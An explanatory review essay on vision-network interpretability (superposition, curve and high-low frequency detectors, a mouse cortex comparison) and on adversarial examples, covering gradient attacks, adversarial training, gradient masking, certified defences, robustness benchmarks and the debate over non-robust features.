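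Take three neurons that respond to beagles, poodles and collies. A beagle gives the activations (1, 0, 0), a poodle (0, 1, 0) and a collie (0, 0, 1). Now let a car give (1, 1, 1), so that the layer stores a fourth feature without a fourth neuron. If n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the three activations, the next layer can compute

beagle = max(0, n₁ − n₂ − n₃)
car = max(0, n₁ + n₂ + n₃ − 2)

and use similar formulas for the other two breeds. A photograph of a beagle gives 1 for beagle and 0 for car, and a photograph of a car gives the reverse. The method breaks down when both are present. A beagle next to a car gives (2, 1, 1), and the beagle output falls to 0. If photographs rarely show both, the network loses little by sharing the neurons. In 2020 this was a conjecture about why superposition happens, and the car circuit was the main example that *Zoom In* gave.

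Superposition makes weights hard to read. If a neuron that responds only to wheels connects to one that responds only to cars, a weight of 0.8 means that wheels count as evidence for cars. If each neuron has five meanings, the same 0.8 covers 5 × 5 = 25 possible connections between meanings. Perhaps the network uses only one of them and the other 24 are side effects that other weights cancel out, but the weight alone doesn't show which one is used. A chain of three such neurons has 125 combinations of meanings.

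Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into one with a separate neuron for each feature, or to train networks that don't mix features. Three years later, *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) still described superposition as the problem his team was trying to solve. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers later applied to language models, are an attempt at the first approach.

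### How much of the network the method explains

The researchers chose curves, dog heads and cars as examples, and these attractive cases may not be typical. In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. That is far more than a few lucky finds, but it is the team's assessment of its own understanding, and only a small fraction of the 3,000 can have had anything like the seven tests for curve detectors. About 7,000 neurons remained unexplained, most of them in the later layers, which are closer to the network's final choice of label. Olah said in the same talk that no one yet understood any non-trivial neural network, and he proposed fully understanding one as a challenge for the field.

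The work was also slow. The team expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. They said that the basic function of a neuron family is usually clear at a glance, and that they spent the extra months exploring the structure they found. Equivariance also reduces the work, because one explanation covers a whole family of rotated copies. Even so, the hand-written curve circuit has about 50,000 weights, less than 1% of the 6.8 million in InceptionV1, a small network by later standards. People could not scale this method up by working harder, and Olah listed very large models among the open problems.

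The tangent-curve account also describes only the large weights going into a curve detector. The researchers did not understand the role of the many smaller ones. Each may be unimportant, but a thousand small weights can add up to as much as one large weight.

*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* offers some evidence on how much the weaker connections matter. It describes an algorithm for AlexNet, an older image classifier with 1,000 output units, one for each category. For each output unit, the algorithm scores every connection by how much it contributes to that unit and removes the lowest-scoring ones. A median of 5% of the connections was enough to keep 85% of the original performance, measured by how well the circuit can stand in for the full network.

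So most connections contribute little to any one category, and someone who ignores them can still get a roughly correct account. But the missing 15% could matter a great deal for some purposes, such as safety research into rare failures, which a rough account may leave out. People also still have to explain the connections the algorithm selects, and 5% of AlexNet's connections, a different 5% for different categories, is far too many for a person to inspect one by one.

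### The same features in other networks and in mice

Universality matters in practice because analysing circuits is so slow. If the same features and circuits form across networks, researchers could build a catalogue and reuse it for each new network. *Zoom In* imagines a "periodic table of visual features". If they don't, months of work on InceptionV1 would reveal little about its successors, and researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

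By 2020, Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They had also seen a couple of these low-level features in networks trained to recognize places rather than objects. Earlier researchers had shown that neurons in different networks can have highly correlated activations, but Olah and colleagues did not consider this enough to show that the networks had learned the same feature. A neuron for fur texture and a neuron for dog bodies would be active on many of the same photographs, even though they detect different things. It would be better evidence if several networks also computed the feature from the same parts, with the same pattern of weights.

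*High-Low Frequency Detectors* partly met this standard in 2021. It reports such detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. The researchers also factorized the weights in AlexNet, a ResNet and another Inception network, and each time recovered one component for fine texture and one for coarse texture, in nearly mirror-image arrangements. The networks therefore share a small circuit as well as a feature. However, all are convolutional networks that learned to label photographs, so they were built from similar components and trained on similar tasks.

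Whether a network learns meaningful features may depend on how it is trained. Olah noted in his talk that some reinforcement-learning agents trained on Atari games seemed mostly not to learn such features, while ImageNet classifiers typically did. If so, researchers who wanted to read a network's computation had a practical reason to start with classifiers, whether or not agents were more dangerous.

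Animal brains are a tougher test of universality, because evolution and experience shaped them rather than gradient descent on ImageNet. Biologists already knew of neurons that respond to curves. High-low frequency detectors were a more interesting case, because researchers had found them first in artificial networks. Some neuroscientists suggested to the Circuits team that brains might contain them too, and *Zoom In* said confirming such a prediction would be extremely strong evidence for universality.

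*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reported something similar in mice. The researchers recorded thousands of neurons in the first cortical area that processes vision while awake mice looked at 5,100 ImageNet photographs. Overnight they trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any image. Then, much as in feature visualization with a diversity term, they used the network to generate 20 images per neuron that differed as much as possible while each having a predicted response of at least 85% of the neuron's maximum. The next day they showed such images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons, the responses averaged 75% of those to the single best image, fairly close to the prediction.

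The 20 images showed that many neurons needed a fixed pattern in one part of their field of view but responded to almost any piece of a particular texture in the other. About 77% of the neurons preferred finer detail in the part that could vary. The researchers then gave their model artificial scenes made of striped regions to see which kind of boundary each neuron preferred. Of the neurons, 39% preferred a boundary where only the fineness of the stripes changed, 22% one where only their direction changed, and 38% one where both did.

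Ding and colleagues wrote that these neurons closely parallel the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks. They had not set out to look for such detectors, and their method assumed little about what it would find, so wishful searching is unlikely to explain the result. (The two lines of research were not entirely separate, since Ding's coauthors include Sophia Sanborn, whom *Zoom In* thanks for discussing connections with neuroscience.) But without a definition fixed in advance, it is harder to say how close a match should count as a success. The 2021 description does not include the contrast between a fixed part and a variable part, and the test with stripes used the model rather than live mice.

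Ding and colleagues' mouse study is good evidence that brains and classifiers can arrive at a similar feature, but it leaves open whether they compute it in the same way. The study examined 706 connected pairs of neurons in a detailed wiring map of one mouse's visual cortex, and found that the receiving neuron tended to tolerate more variation than the neuron sending to it. It did not show that the mouse builds its two-part neurons from one group of fine-texture cells and one group of coarse-texture cells, as InceptionV1 does.

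Other evidence suggests the resemblance has limits. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared networks with primate vision on three benchmarks. For years, networks that did better on vision tasks had also been closer matches to primate perception and neural responses. As networks approached or passed human accuracy, this match stopped improving and in some cases got worse, perhaps because the newer networks use visual strategies that primates don't. This is compatible with the mouse result, since two systems can share early features and combine them differently later. High-low frequency detectors appear about a third of the way through a network, and the mouse neurons are in the first visual area of the cortex. Neither finding tests the deeper layers, where InceptionV1 builds its detectors for dog heads and cars.

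## Adversarial examples and the attempts to train them away

A classifier can contain sensible detectors for curves and dog heads and still mislabel a photograph after a change too small for a person to notice. Since 2013, researchers have tried to train classifiers that resist such changes. They have made progress, but the top-ranked classifier of small photographs still gets about a quarter of attacked images wrong. Many defences that seemed to do better failed against attacks designed specifically for them.

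### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a classifier f give an image x a chosen wrong label l:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An exact solution is hard to find for a neural network, so they minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the label l. They succeeded with every image they tried on every network they studied. AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", although the alterations were almost impossible to see.

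Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons misclassified every adversarially altered digit when the typical change to a pixel was 0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. The harmful changes are therefore rare among all possible small changes, and a developer who tests a classifier with random noise will probably miss them.

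Altered digits made to fool one network also fooled others, though less often. Digits designed to fool a network with 200 neurons per hidden layer fooled one with 100 per layer 20% of the time, and digits designed for the smaller network fooled the larger one 7% of the time. Some altered digits also fooled networks trained on a different set of images. An attacker who can't see a network's weights can therefore train a substitute, make images that fool it, and try them on the original network.

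### One step along the sign of the gradient

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* replaced this slow search with a formula. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the inputs, s = wᵀx, and the attacker may change each input by at most ε. This limit is the perturbation budget, and for a change η it is written ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε. Changing input i by ηᵢ moves the score by wᵢηᵢ. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, so η = ε sign(w). The total effect is

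wᵀη = ε Σ|wᵢ| = εmn,

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The largest change to any single input stays at ε, but the effect on the score grows with n.

Suppose the correct label's lead over a wrong one is a linear function of InceptionV1's 150,528 inputs, with weights that average 0.01 in absolute value. An attacker who changes each input by one brightness level out of 255, in the direction that reduces the lead, lowers it by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9. A lead of 2 then becomes −3.9. If only those two labels matter, the softmax probability of the correct label falls from 0.88 to 0.02.

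If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel. With every weight of size 0.01, the typical effect is εm√n ≈ 0.015, about 390 times smaller. Szegedy and colleagues' networks were not linear, but the same cancellation may explain why random noise barely affected them.

For a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient of the training loss J with respect to the image:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ)

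This is the fast gradient sign method, and it needs only one backward pass. The invisible step that changed GoogLeNet's label had an ε of 0.007. In MNIST images, pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the digits after larger changes. An ε of 0.25 on MNIST gave one network an error rate of 89.4%.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks bend more along this attack's direction than along random directions, so the attack's success doesn't prove that networks are nearly linear around each image.

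### Training on attacked images

A cheap attack makes it practical to train on attacked images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gave equal weight to the loss on each original image and the loss on its attacked copy:

½J(x) + ½J(x′)

The program recomputes x′ as the weights change, so the network always trains against attacks on its current version. Error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more. The adversarially trained network also did slightly better on ordinary digits, but when an attack did fool it, its average confidence was still high, at 81%.

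But a network may learn to withstand a one-step attack and nothing else. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore trained against projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(xₜ))]

L is the loss and α is the step size. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to the limit. For example, a pixel might start at a brightness of 100 out of 255, with a budget ε of 8 and a step size of 2. If the gradient keeps the same sign, the pixel goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient changes sign after the second step, the pixel moves back from 104 to 102. The one-step attack would have moved the pixel straight to 108 using only the gradient computed at 100.

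Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of training as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change δ, within the budget, that most increases the loss on image x with correct label y. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights θ to minimize the average (E) of this worst-case loss over the data. In practice, the program attacks each batch of training images with projected gradient descent, then trains on the attacked images as usual. If the loss were low for every allowed δ, no attack within the budget could succeed.

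Projected gradient descent may not find the worst δ, because it can stop at a local maximum. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues attacked several images from 100,000 random starting points each. The attacks ended at many different images, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. This is good evidence, though not proof, that other gradient-based attacks won't do much better, but a rare, much worse δ could still exist.

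They tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories, such as "frog" and "truck". Attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3%. With ordinary training, their network labelled 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly. With adversarial training, it labelled 87.3% correctly, falling to 56.1% after a one-step attack and 45.8% after a 20-step attack. On MNIST, with a limit of 30%, accuracy was 98.8% on unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried.

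In one further experiment, networks trained on one-step attacks with a large budget had no resistance to the many-step attack. In another, small networks trained against the many-step attack gave every image the same label, even though they could learn the ordinary task. Resisting attacks apparently takes a much larger network than labelling unaltered images does. Mądry and colleagues concluded that robust networks might be within reach, but this proved too optimistic for CIFAR-10.

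### Hidden gradients and the attacks that get around them

A defence can also score well by making the gradient useless to the attacker, which researchers call gradient masking. For example, a program might round every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before the image reaches the classifier. A very small change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack cannot use it to choose how to change the image.

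The classifier's errors are still there, however. With a budget of 0.03, an attacker can move a pixel from 0.54 to 0.57, which the program rounds to 0.6 instead of 0.5, so the rounding enlarges the change from 0.03 to 0.1. To find such changes, the attacker keeps the rounding when computing the output but ignores it when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough over many steps.

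In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed this attack and used two others against different kinds of masking. Some defences transform the image at random, so each gradient reflects only one draw. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws. Other defences pass the image through a long chain of computations, in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. The attacker avoids the chain by rewriting the problem in terms of other variables.

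They tried these attacks on nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine argued that their methods withstood attackers with full access to the network, and none offered a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, while keeping to the perturbation budget that each paper had set. The six were left with accuracies between 0% and 9%, and the seventh kept 55% on handwritten digits. (Some of the papers also combined their defence with adversarial training; these figures are for the defence alone.)

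The other two papers used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy, close to the figure they had reported, and a variant of their method kept 15% when the perturbations were limited to about half the size. This was much stronger evidence for the method than the original results, because it came from people who had tried to break it and failed.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that should make researchers suspect masking, such as a one-step attack doing better than a many-step attack, an attacker who can't see the gradient doing better than one who can, or an attack failing even with an unlimited budget. Mądry and colleagues had noticed a case like the last in an earlier paper, which reported 70% accuracy with a budget of 0.7, although a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey.

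Because of these results, researchers now judge new defences by adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. These attacks take time and skill to design, and their results are hard to compare between papers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) therefore ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It generally excludes defences that use randomness, have zero gradients or run an optimization inside the classifier, because these features often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. Researchers can also submit adaptive attacks, and the benchmark records the lowest accuracy anyone has found. That figure is an upper limit on the defence's true accuracy under attack, because someone may later find a stronger attack.

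### Certified defences

A certificate proves a limit on what any attack within the budget can do. For a linear score, the sum from earlier proves that the score can't move by more than ε Σ|wᵢ|. With weights (1, 1, −1, −1) and a budget of 0.1, the limit is 0.4. If the correct label leads by 0.5, no allowed change to those four pixels can change the predicted label.

In a network with a hidden layer, a change to the image can switch neurons on or off, which changes the gradient. The number of on-off combinations doubles with every neuron, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. A relaxation replaces the exact problem with an easier one whose worst case is at least as bad. If the classifier is still correct in the easier problem's worst case, it is also correct in the real one.

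However, the limit may be far too pessimistic. For example, if two neurons both compute max(0, x) and the output subtracts one from the other, the output is always 0. But if x lies between 0 and 0.1, a method that bounds each neuron separately can only show that the output lies between −0.1 and 0.1. A semidefinite relaxation also tracks products of pairs of quantities, so it retains some information about how they vary together.

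Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang used such a relaxation for networks with one hidden layer in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018). The resulting bound is differentiable, so they could train the network to tighten it. On MNIST, they proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the network's test error above 35%.

The guaranteed accuracy is low compared with other MNIST results. An ordinary convolutional network misreads about 0.7% of unaltered digits. Mądry and colleagues' network misread 10.7% under the strongest attack they tried, which had three times the perturbation budget. The certified network may do much better in practice, but the proof guarantees only 65% accuracy, and that is for a small network on an easy task. Cleverer attacks overturned most of the ICLR defences, but they can't overturn this guarantee.

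Later that year, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) extended the approach to any network whose neurons replace negative totals with zero. The new relaxation gave tighter limits and produced meaningful guarantees for three networks that had not been trained with it in mind. Another method, randomized smoothing, classifies many copies of the image, each with different random noise added, and combines the answers. Its guarantee holds with high probability, but each photograph may need a thousand passes through the network.

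These certificates cover only the changes they were written for. A proof for a budget of 0.1 doesn't cover a budget of 0.2 or a rotated digit.

### Whether real attackers make tiny changes

Most of this research assumes an attacker who may change every pixel slightly and do nothing else. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a restriction like this as a security problem should give at least one convincing example of where it applies, preferably based on real systems.

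It is hard to find convincing examples of real attacks that depend on tiny changes to an image. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, write over it or choose another picture, and has no reason to keep each pixel within 3% of its original value. Someone who wants to confuse a car's camera has to alter a physical object and has little control over individual pixels. A defence against tiny changes would stop neither.

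The criticism has less force against people who study tiny changes for other reasons. They may want to know what a classifier has learned, or whether training can make a network behave correctly on every input in a precisely defined set. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) calls adversarial examples a warm-up problem for aligning more powerful systems, which is a reason to study them even without a plausible attacker. Keeping the changes small also leaves little argument about the correct label, because the altered picture should still show the same object.

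Adversarial training is of limited use if networks learn to resist only the particular changes they trained on. Kang, Sun and colleagues examined this in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) by attacking ImageNet classifiers in ways they had not met in training. They designed four new attacks and found that existing defences gave little protection against unforeseen ones. They concluded that measuring robustness only by small changes to each pixel gives a narrow picture.

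Testing against a wider range of attacks answers only part of the criticism. A defence can't succeed as easily by fitting one rule, but researchers invented these attacks too, and an unfamiliar attack isn't necessarily realistic.

Classifiers can also be tested on images degraded by ordinary causes rather than by an attacker. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 classifiers on photographs with heavy artificial fog. The one with ordinary training was right 74% of the time, and the three with adversarial training were right between 22% and 39% of the time. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which can help on CIFAR-10 when results are averaged over many kinds of damage, such as noise and blur. One network trained this way in 2021 scored 83% on that average, against 73% for an ordinary one. On ImageNet, however, an adversarially trained network scored 36% in the same kind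 of test, and an ordinary one scored 39%. A high score against tiny adversarial changes is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is reliable in general.

### Image robustness in 2026

These are the leading results in Croce and colleagues' tables for attackers who may change every pixel value within a fixed budget:

| Images | Budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
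| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (1,000 labels) | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Ordinary classifiers score 0% under attack on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so adversarial training has helped a great deal. Scores on CIFAR-10 have also risen steadily in the same table, from 49% for one adversarially trained network from 2019 to 71% for the best entry from 2023. The leading network dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first on CIFAR-10 in June 2026. Much of the gain came from larger networks and more training images, including synthetic ones.

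Robust classifiers make more mistakes than ordinary ones on unaltered images, and papers often understate this loss of accuracy by leaving out a comparison with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with the best ordinary classifiers. On average, the robust models were 12 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 29 points less on CIFAR-100 and 18 points less on ImageNet. Part of that gap is due to the better network designs of the best ordinary classifiers. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the robust models were about 8, 17 and 9 points less accurate, respectively. These smaller gaps are a fairer measure of the accuracy lost through adversarial training, although many of the CIFAR matches are approximate.

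*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) introduced a new kind of defence that seemed to avoid most of this drawback. It reported accuracy under AutoAttack of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, and 78% and 51% with some. The classifier processes each photograph at four resolutions, with random noise, shifts and changes of contrast. It also collects label scores from several intermediate layers, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car often leaves the predictions from earlier layers unchanged. It adjusts these scores so that no single layer or label dominates. Then, for each label, it uses something like the third-highest score across the layers rather than the average, so that one layer with a badly wrong score can't decide the result.

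Fort and Lakshminarayanan also pointed out that images optimized to fool their classifier looked to people like the target object rather than noise. They took this as a sign that the classifier processed images more as people do. The result also suggested that the classifier's gradients were not masked.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the defense was much less accurate under stronger attacks than under AutoAttack, a standard test. They used the released code to train the version without adversarial training, which had an accuracy of 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. A plain projected-gradient attack with 500 steps lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 54%. Next, they designed altered images against a copy of the classifier that simply averaged the layers' scores, and testing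 those images on the original classifier lowered accuracy to 33%. Averaging the gradient over the random transformations, taking more steps and changing the loss reduced it to 11%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell to 14%.

None of these techniques was new, and Zhang and colleagues remarked that breaking a defence had become mostly a matter of applying known methods carefully. Fort found a bug in the first version of their report that had allowed changes ten times larger than the budget. The corrected figures come from only 100 test images per dataset, but the fall in accuracy is far too large to be chance. The versions with adversarial training were not public, so the 78% result has not been tested against this attack. There is good reason to doubt that result, because it rests on the same AutoAttack test that had overestimated the simpler version's robustness.

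If clever designs keep failing, perhaps larger training runs will succeed. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the network that leads the CIFAR-10 table and estimated how far scale could take the method. One of their formulas for the loss under attack, in the ideal case of perfect synthetic training images, is

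L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The constants A, B, α, β and E come from fitting the formula to many training runs. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. Bartoldson and colleagues converted the loss into accuracy and predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%. They estimated that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. Their record network needed somewhat more than 10²¹, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion. It also assumes that nobody finds a more efficient training method.

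To see why accuracy might level off, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team label the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had got wrong. The three labelled about 64% of them correctly. If people would also be right about the other 7,371 images, their average accuracy is 90.5%, against 73.7% for the network. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or, in 39% of these images, made it look like a different object. Without the invalid images, the network scored 79.5% and people 96.5%.

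So the benchmark contains some questions with no right answer, and a perfect score is not a sensible goal. The close match between the predicted ceiling and the human score is weaker evidence than it seems. The human score comes from only three people, all members of the research team with a stake in the result. Attacks on a more robust network would also probably produce more images that fool people, which would lower the human score.

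The comparison also favours the people, because the attacker designed the images to fool the network. The people's 17-point lead doesn't show how they would do against images designed to fool humans. Salvatore and colleagues concluded in 2026 that networks were still nowhere near as robust as human vision. They attributed this to the enormous range of images that a classifier will confidently call a cat, most of which are meaningless to a person.

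## What the failures showed about the features classifiers learn

In 2019 a group at MIT found evidence that some of the tiny patterns attackers change in an image also help a classifier label ordinary photographs, although people can't see them. This suggests that adversarial examples don't come only from too little data or a badly fitted network, so better training may not eliminate them.

### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

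Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, defined a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the most damaging change δ that the perturbation budget allows:

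E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose each picture of a dog or cat is described by two numbers, each of which follows a bell curve within each class. The first averages 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only 0.2 for dogs and −0.2 for cats, but with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sign of the first number gives the right label 84% of the time, and the sign of the second gives it 98% of the time.

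Suppose an attacker can shift either number by 0.3. For dogs, the first number's average can fall from 1 to 0.7, which still points to "dog". The second number's average can fall from 0.2 to −0.1, which points to "cat", so the second number is a useful but non-robust feature. Ordinary training gives it most of the weight because it rewards only accuracy.

### Training on photographs with the wrong labels

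To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, then altered each training photograph so that this network would give it the next label on the list, and relabeled it to match. A deer was labeled "dog", a dog "frog" and a truck "airplane". The alterations typically changed a pixel value by about 2 brightness levels out of 255, so people still saw the original object. Finally, they trained a new network on these pictures in the usual way and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

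A network could learn to predict the training labels in two ways. It could learn the visible rule, such as calling anything that looks like a dog a "frog", which would give it almost no correct answers on the real test. Or it could learn the invisible patterns in the alterations. The new network labelled 43.7% of the real test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers shifted the test labels in the same way as the training labels, so that "frog" became the right answer for a dog, it scored only 16.2%. The network had therefore relied more on the invisible patterns than on the visible rule.

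The new network had never seen a dog labelled "dog", so it could only have learned to recognize dogs from what the attack had added to photographs of deer. That addition must therefore resemble something in real photographs of dogs.

A control experiment supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure but attacked an adversarially trained network. Small changes seldom fool such a network, so the altered pictures should contain few useful invisible patterns. This time the new network learned the visible rule, scoring 5.8% on the real labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones.

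When the researchers instead chose each wrong label at random, accuracy on real photographs rose to 63.3%. On nine broad animal categories from ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with shifted ones. But dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories in that set, so the results are easier to interpret for CIFAR-10, where all ten labels are equally common.

A second experiment tried instead to remove the non-robust features. For each training photograph, the researchers took an unrelated photograph and adjusted it until the two produced nearly the same activations in an adversarially trained network's last layer before the scores. The resulting picture keeps the features that the robust network uses and little else. They then trained a new network on these pictures without adversarial training. For comparison, they made another set by matching the activations of an ordinary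 network. In the table, the budget is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | Attack, budget 0.25 | Attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, pictures matched to a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
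| Ordinary training, pictures matched to an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images made the network about half as robust as adversarial training did at the smaller perturbation budget, so its vulnerability to adversarial examples comes partly from the data.

Non-robust features could also explain why an attack on one network often fools another. If the patterns are in the data, separately trained networks will tend to learn the same ones. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, points out that this overlap is hard to explain if each network has its own accidental quirks. Ilyas and colleagues tested the shared-pattern explanation with five network designs. The better a design learned from the wrongly labelled pictures, the more often attacks on the original network also fooled ordinary networks of that design.

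### The discussion in *Distill*

In August 2019 *Distill* published six comments on the paper with replies from its authors. Chris Olah and Ludwig Schubert, who had helped develop feature visualization, organized the exchange. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer et al., 2019) reports that two commenters who had been sceptical, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each replicated the experiment with wrong labels. Their disagreement with the MIT group was therefore about what the result meant.

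Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the attack also adds faint traces of visible features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. With random labels, the attack raises the feature's average agreement with the labels from 0 to 0.1, which a network could learn from. With shifted labels this can't happen, because the attack only raises the agreement from −1 to −0.9, so the feature still points away from the assigned label.

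Goh trained a simple classifier on ten features that he could prove were robust. Its accuracy on real photographs was 23.5% after training on the random labels and 6.8%, which is below chance, after training on the shifted labels. Robust features therefore explain part of the 63.3% result, but they don't explain the 43.7% result.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are unaltered. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and had it label the training photographs. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 photographs that the first had mislabeled, keeping the wrong labels. The new network scored 49.7% on the correctly labeled test set. Wallace concluded that wrong labels from a trained network pass on some of what that network had learned, and that the MIT result was one case of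 this.

In reply, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed that the new network copies features from the old one, but said this was their own hypothesis. If the old network calls a horse in a green field a "frog", the new one can learn that green backgrounds suggest frogs, which is often true in CIFAR-10. The old network can pass on only the useful features it already has. A difference in how the two experiments label pictures also favours the MIT group. Wallace's labels carry information because the old network chose them picture by picture. In the version with shifted labels, the true category alone determines each label, so whatever the new network learned about real dogs must have come from the altered pixels.

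The most serious challenge came from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran designed an attack that pushes a photograph towards the wrong label for one network while pushing it towards the right label for ten others. The altered photographs fooled the target network 99.3% of the time but a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, whereas a standard attack fooled the new network 82.5% of the time. When he repeated the MIT experiment with these photographs, the new network scored 2.8% on real labels and 70.8% on shifted ones. It had learned nothing useful from the alterations, which shows that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network.

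Nakkiran also built a task with no non-robust features by any reasonable definition. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But when a network was trained on 10,000 pictures until it had memorized the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to alter its answer. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data.

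The MIT group replied that they had not meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that fixing the quirks would not be enough, because the useful features would remain. This is a fair defence of the experiments, though the paper's title implies a broader claim. Nakkiran's replication also shows that the size of the effect depends on the attack. With a standard attack that limited the change to each pixel, his new network scored 23.7% on the real labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones, so it relied more on the visible rule here.

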